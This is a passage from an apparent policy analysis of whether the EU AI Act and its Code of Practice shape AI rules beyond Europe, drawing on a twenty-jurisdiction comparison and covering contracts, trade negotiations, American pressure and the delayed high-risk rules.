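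A company has reason to follow the stricter EU rules everywhere if that would cost less than running a separate version for other markets. To comply with the GDPR, many companies rebuilt the systems that store personal data and record consent, and they then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries.

Christoph (2026), whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that AI works the same way. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full documentation and others the minimum. This costs little because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may mean changing the model itself. But the EU would have to specify its requirements early, before companies settle on their own interim methods, which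 are costly to unify later. Christoph therefore thinks time is running out for a Brussels effect.

Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

Each argument fits a different part of the Code. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests about weapons, customers in Brazil get the same model. The developer also has to protect the model from theft everywhere, because a stolen copy works anywhere. But reports to the AI Office need not be shared with other governments, and a company can switch some filters on or off by country. The Code's safeguards are therefore likely to spread further than its disclosures, so other countries may get safer models without their governments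 learning much about them.

It is hard to show that the Code caused any of this. Some developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, and California now requires them too. Companies can also respond to EU rules by staying out of the EU market. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) reported that technology firms were increasingly withholding new services from Europeans and blaming EU laws.

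### Rules that travel through contracts

The Act can also affect companies through their customers. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examined how this could happen in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. If a European lender relies on a credit score that a company in Lagos produced with AI, the Act may apply to that company directly. Even if it doesn't apply, the lender may demand evidence about the system's data, testing and security before signing a contract. An African bank that buys AI from a European supplier needs similar information from the supplier.

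Okoro and Radeljić worked from public documents and had no access to confidential contracts or interviews, so they show how the pressure could work but not how common it is. They cite Hoch and Mügge's *EU Influence in Global AI Governance and Its Limits* (2025) to caution that EU rules do not affect every foreign market in the same way. The delay of the high-risk rules is one reason for caution, because those rules cover credit scoring and a European lender has less reason to ask for evidence until the rules apply.

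A contract clause may also do little for the people the rules are meant to protect. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, argues that whether people can challenge harmful outcomes matters more than whether companies mention the Act in their policies.

### Twenty jurisdictions and one close follower

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether governments copy the Act's rules for models. They mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026. Seventeen are outside the EU, and the other three are France, Germany and the EU itself. The researchers chose jurisdictions where no developer had trained a frontier model, which they defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This criterion excluded the US and China. They also sought a spread of regions and considered which languages their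 team could cover. Because the sample is not random, its percentages do not describe the rest of the world.

The researchers read laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and recorded every provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They noted who had each duty and whether it was binding. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that too. Of the 382 provisions they found in 101 documents, only 22% were in binding law, and more than half of those were from the EU and Brazil.

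Schwab and colleagues' findings show which of the EU's main rules for models exist elsewhere in the sample. They do not count how many jurisdictions follow the EU, and a single number would be misleading because a government can copy one part of the Act and ignore the rest.

| Binding rule or power in force | EU | South Korea | The other 16 outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute helps trigger duties** | Above 10²⁵ operations, though the provider can contest it | 10²⁶ operations, if the model also meets two other conditions | None |
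| **Providers in all sectors must assess risks** | Yes | Yes | None; Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills |
| **Developers must evaluate their models** | Yes | Yes | None; the same four have bills |
| **Providers must report serious incidents** | Yes | No | None |
| **The body that evaluates models can act on the results** | Yes, the AI Office | No | None |

Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to carry out evaluations, but they count Article 30 of South Korea's law as such a requirement in their detailed findings. South Korea is thus the only close follower of the EU, and its law differs on important points. For example, the EU presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, while South Korea's rules for the most capable models do not cover such a model.

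Governments have borrowed most from the Act's rules for high-risk uses. Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions other than South Korea took up only these rules, and that none adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name. The EU itself has postponed the high-risk rules.

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers measured it. As they acknowledge, they took their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to cover them well. Their method also records a rule's legal form and can miss its practical force. Japan has no binding rules in the sample, but a Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

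### Why most governments have not copied the Act

Chile's legislature has been considering an AI bill since 2024. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to pass in its present form. One said that the government's revised text was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act and that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

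Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, according to Bologa in *Burying the Brussels Effect*. But Norway takes part in the EU's single market and routinely adopts the rules that govern it, so its decision is weak evidence of the Act's appeal elsewhere. Switzerland emphasises compatibility with the EU and is wary of adding similar requirements of its own. A reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that Switzerland relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU. If so, the Act has reduced Switzerland's need to copy it.

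Most of the other governments in the sample cannot easily regulate the companies that train frontier models, but they already have regulators for banks, online platforms and suppliers to the state. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI. Writing rules for a bank that uses a model is much easier than creating an office to inspect the model's developer in California.

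In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) report that critics of the Brussels effect also think EU rules may fit developing countries badly, because these countries have different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. A government that copied the Act without enough engineers or inspectors could end up with legal duties and no way to check whether they are met. Okoro and Radeljić likewise advise African regulators to adapt their existing controls rather than reproduce the Act as national law.

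The Act has still had some influence abroad. Crum (2025) argues in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that this influence fits "experimentalist" governance better than a Brussels effect. In that model, governments try different rules for a shared problem and learn from one another's results. South Korea's law fits this model because it uses the EU's idea of a compute threshold but sets a different number and adds other conditions.

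Other governments can also benefit from EU powers without copying EU law. Iradukunda suggests that they keep their own incident databases, using the Code's categories of harm, and share them with the AI Office. The Office could then demand information from the developer or require it to reduce the risk. The arrangement would be unequal because the better-resourced partner would decide which cases to pursue and how.

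### What the Act changes in negotiations

The AI Act gives the EU a fallback, because it applies to companies that sell models in Europe even if talks on an international agreement fail. The EU can therefore refuse a bad agreement more easily than a government without such a law. It can also draw on tested definitions and a working regulator in the talks.

A government that can fall back on its own law has less reason to push for strong wording in international agreements, as the Commission's concessions in the Council of Europe talks suggest. The summits do not show that the AI Act has strengthened the EU's negotiating position either. The Act did not prevent warnings about severe risks from disappearing from the summit declarations after it entered into force, though it probably did not cause their removal.

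The AI Act also limits what the EU can accept. According to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), governments differ over whether they want harmonised global rules and on what terms. The EU's terms are largely fixed in the Act. If the G7 offered a binding agreement to recognise each other's safety tests, but only for models above 10²⁶ operations, the EU would still have to decide how to treat models between its own threshold and the new one. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but dropping one of the Act's duties would require new legislation.

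This limit rarely matters for declarations, which are too vague to conflict with the AI Act, but it does matter for treaties, as it did over national security in the Council of Europe talks.

The AI Act can help EU negotiators even where it limits what they can concede, because a negotiator who can truthfully say that the law does not allow a concession may not have to make it. However, the EU can change the Act fairly quickly. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to delay the high-risk rules, and the EU adopted them less than eight months later. Other governments may therefore be less willing to believe that the rest of the Act is fixed.

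### A reason to wait, or a first draft

Declarations can delay laws because a minister who has just signed one can tell parliament that work is under way and that national rules should wait for the result. Britain, the clearest example, now wants international principles before its promised law on frontier models. It is unclear whether international talks caused the delay or only gave the government an argument for it.

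The spread of institutes that test models is harder to interpret. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments promised to build expertise in evaluation, and many did. Schwab and colleagues found bodies that evaluate models in 11 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. They describe a common sequence of "capacity first, obligation deferred". This could be sensible preparation, or it could let governments do the work that nobody opposes and put off the rest.

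There is better evidence that voluntary texts can lead to law. The Hiroshima code influenced the AI Act, and in California, the weakness of voluntary reporting became an argument for binding rules. South Korea's framework law dates from January 2025, eight months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit, though the timing does not prove that the summit influenced the law.

Golpayegani and colleagues looked for a similar change in the language of official texts. They studied 13 documents from 2018 to 2025, eight of them from the EU. A legal researcher read six of the documents closely and labelled the important ideas. The team also used software to group sentences with similar meanings in each document, and two experts named the groups.

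The early EU documents were mostly about ethics and trustworthy AI. The later ones, particularly the AI Act and its guidelines, focused on enforcement, risk categories and technical compliance. Golpayegani and colleagues call this shift a "regulatory turn". They also found that accountability, a central idea in the EU's early ethics guidelines, became less prominent.

The change fits the idea that principles help lead to law, at least in the EU. But it proves little about cause, because a legal text and the guidelines for applying it will naturally discuss compliance more than an ethics code does. The AI Act is the only regulation among the 13 documents, and none is a summit declaration, so the study cannot show whether the Bletchley or New Delhi declarations sped up any legislation.

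Golpayegani and colleagues also found that institutions often use the same words for different values. Governments may agree to support "trustworthy" AI because each can interpret the word differently. This makes a declaration easier to sign but less useful for drafting law, since legislators still have to decide what the word requires.

Natorski describes a related pattern in international texts, which regularly pair the opportunities of AI with its risks. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, balances "enormous global opportunities" with the danger of catastrophic harm. A government can endorse both points without giving anything up, but a regulator has to decide when a risk is serious enough to keep a useful model off the market.

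Non-binding rules can change behaviour if the body that issues them has power over those who receive them. Schwab and colleagues cite the central bank of the United Arab Emirates. Its AI guidance is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Summit declarations lack such authority, so they are a much weaker substitute for law than guidance from a national regulator.

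### American pressure and the delayed rules

American pressure on EU digital rules went further than JD Vance's warning in Paris. On 25 August 2025, Trump threatened on Truth Social to put additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American chips. In November, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told EU ministers in Brussels that lower American tariffs on steel and aluminium depended on changes to EU digital rules.

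These threats mainly concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, not the AI Act. But a government that wants to avoid tariffs may become more careful with all its digital rules.

The campaign within Europe for a delay is equally well documented. The Commission that took office in December 2024 had promised simpler rules and a more competitive economy. Mario Draghi, a former European Central Bank president who had written a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, wanted to pause the Act's main high-risk provisions. In support of change, Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in 2024, 15 from China and three from the EU, and argues that the Act seems designed to widen that gap.

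Those numbers cannot show that the Act's duties for models held European developers back, because the duties began only in August 2025. Fear of future rules may have discouraged some investment, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that Europe's real obstacles are persistent underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. If that is right, delaying the high-risk rules will save some companies money but do little to produce a European rival to OpenAI.

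The Commission gave a more practical reason for the delay, saying that the technical standards and guidance companies needed to comply were not ready. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, though it does not rule out a political motive as well.

The claim that American pressure caused the delay is an inference, and the EU's choice of which rules to postpone is evidence against it. If the EU had wanted to satisfy Washington, it would more likely have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, the strictest of which fall mostly on American developers. Lutnick made his demand days after the Commission proposed the delay, so it cannot have prompted the proposal, though earlier threats might have contributed.

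The US can influence EU law through competition, without threats or requests. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes how European leaders called for a pause because they feared falling behind as the US moved towards lighter rules. A European company that sees its American rivals face fewer rules will lobby its own government for relief.

The 2026 amendments also made smaller changes. According to Schwab and colleagues, the EU removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity, which could have extended the Code beyond the companies that signed it. This benefits companies like Meta, which refused to sign. But the EU also required some providers to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of to national authorities, which gives the office more information.

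Any future American influence may be easiest to exert on enforcement, and harder to detect there. Delaying a law takes a public vote, but the Commission can postpone an investigation or choose a milder remedy without explaining whether trade played a part. The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test of American pressure than the delay was, because both companies are American and the Commission can choose how far to go.

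### Is access to the European market enough?

Sceptics of EU influence first point to how few frontier developers Europe has. Schwab and colleagues note that governments without such developers must deal with models built elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax. Even Mistral, the EU's best-known developer, fell below Schwab and colleagues' frontier threshold, according to outside estimates.

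Leicht (2026) argues that EU technology rules used to spread partly because few people outside the industry paid attention to them. The White House now pays attention, which makes it politically risky for the EU to act against an American developer.

The Centre for European Reform makes the best case that the EU can keep its influence. The EU is the world's largest importer of digital services, its markets are relatively open, and there are few alternative global standards, so a company that wants European customers has to deal with EU rules wherever it has its headquarters. On this view, if EU influence fades, it will be mainly because lawmakers became overconfident and wrote bad laws. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* similarly treats good regulation as a condition of influence in a field as fast-moving as AI.

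The lack of alternatives to EU rules may not last. Brookings cited a warning from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that the EU could lose its advantage as other countries build their own capacity to regulate technology. California and South Korea already offer other governments different models.

The argument from market access is stronger for models sold in Europe. The Commission has already obtained information from OpenAI and Anthropic that most other governments could only request, even though Europe has no comparable developer. More European developers would not add to the Commission's legal powers.

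The EU's threat to close its market works only if the company expects the EU to carry it out and would lose more than the EU would. If the EU recalled a model, European businesses that relied on it would be hurt, while the developer would keep its customers elsewhere. A larger choice of models, including European ones, would make the threat more credible because customers could switch. This is a better reason to want European developers than the idea that only countries with their own developers can regulate the technology.

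The European Liberal Forum's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* argues that Europe should move from exporting regulation to real governance and turn its regulatory strength into strategic capability. For the AI Office, that would mean hiring enough people to use its powers fully.

Market access gives the EU the least influence over models that are not for sale. A developer that trains a dangerous model in the US and uses it only for its own research has no European sales of that model to lose. The Commission could still put pressure on the company through the products it does sell in Europe, but it would first have to know that the model existed. It would depend on the company, a whistleblower or the US government to tell it. An international agreement to share such information would therefore give the EU knowledge that its own law cannot reliably provide.
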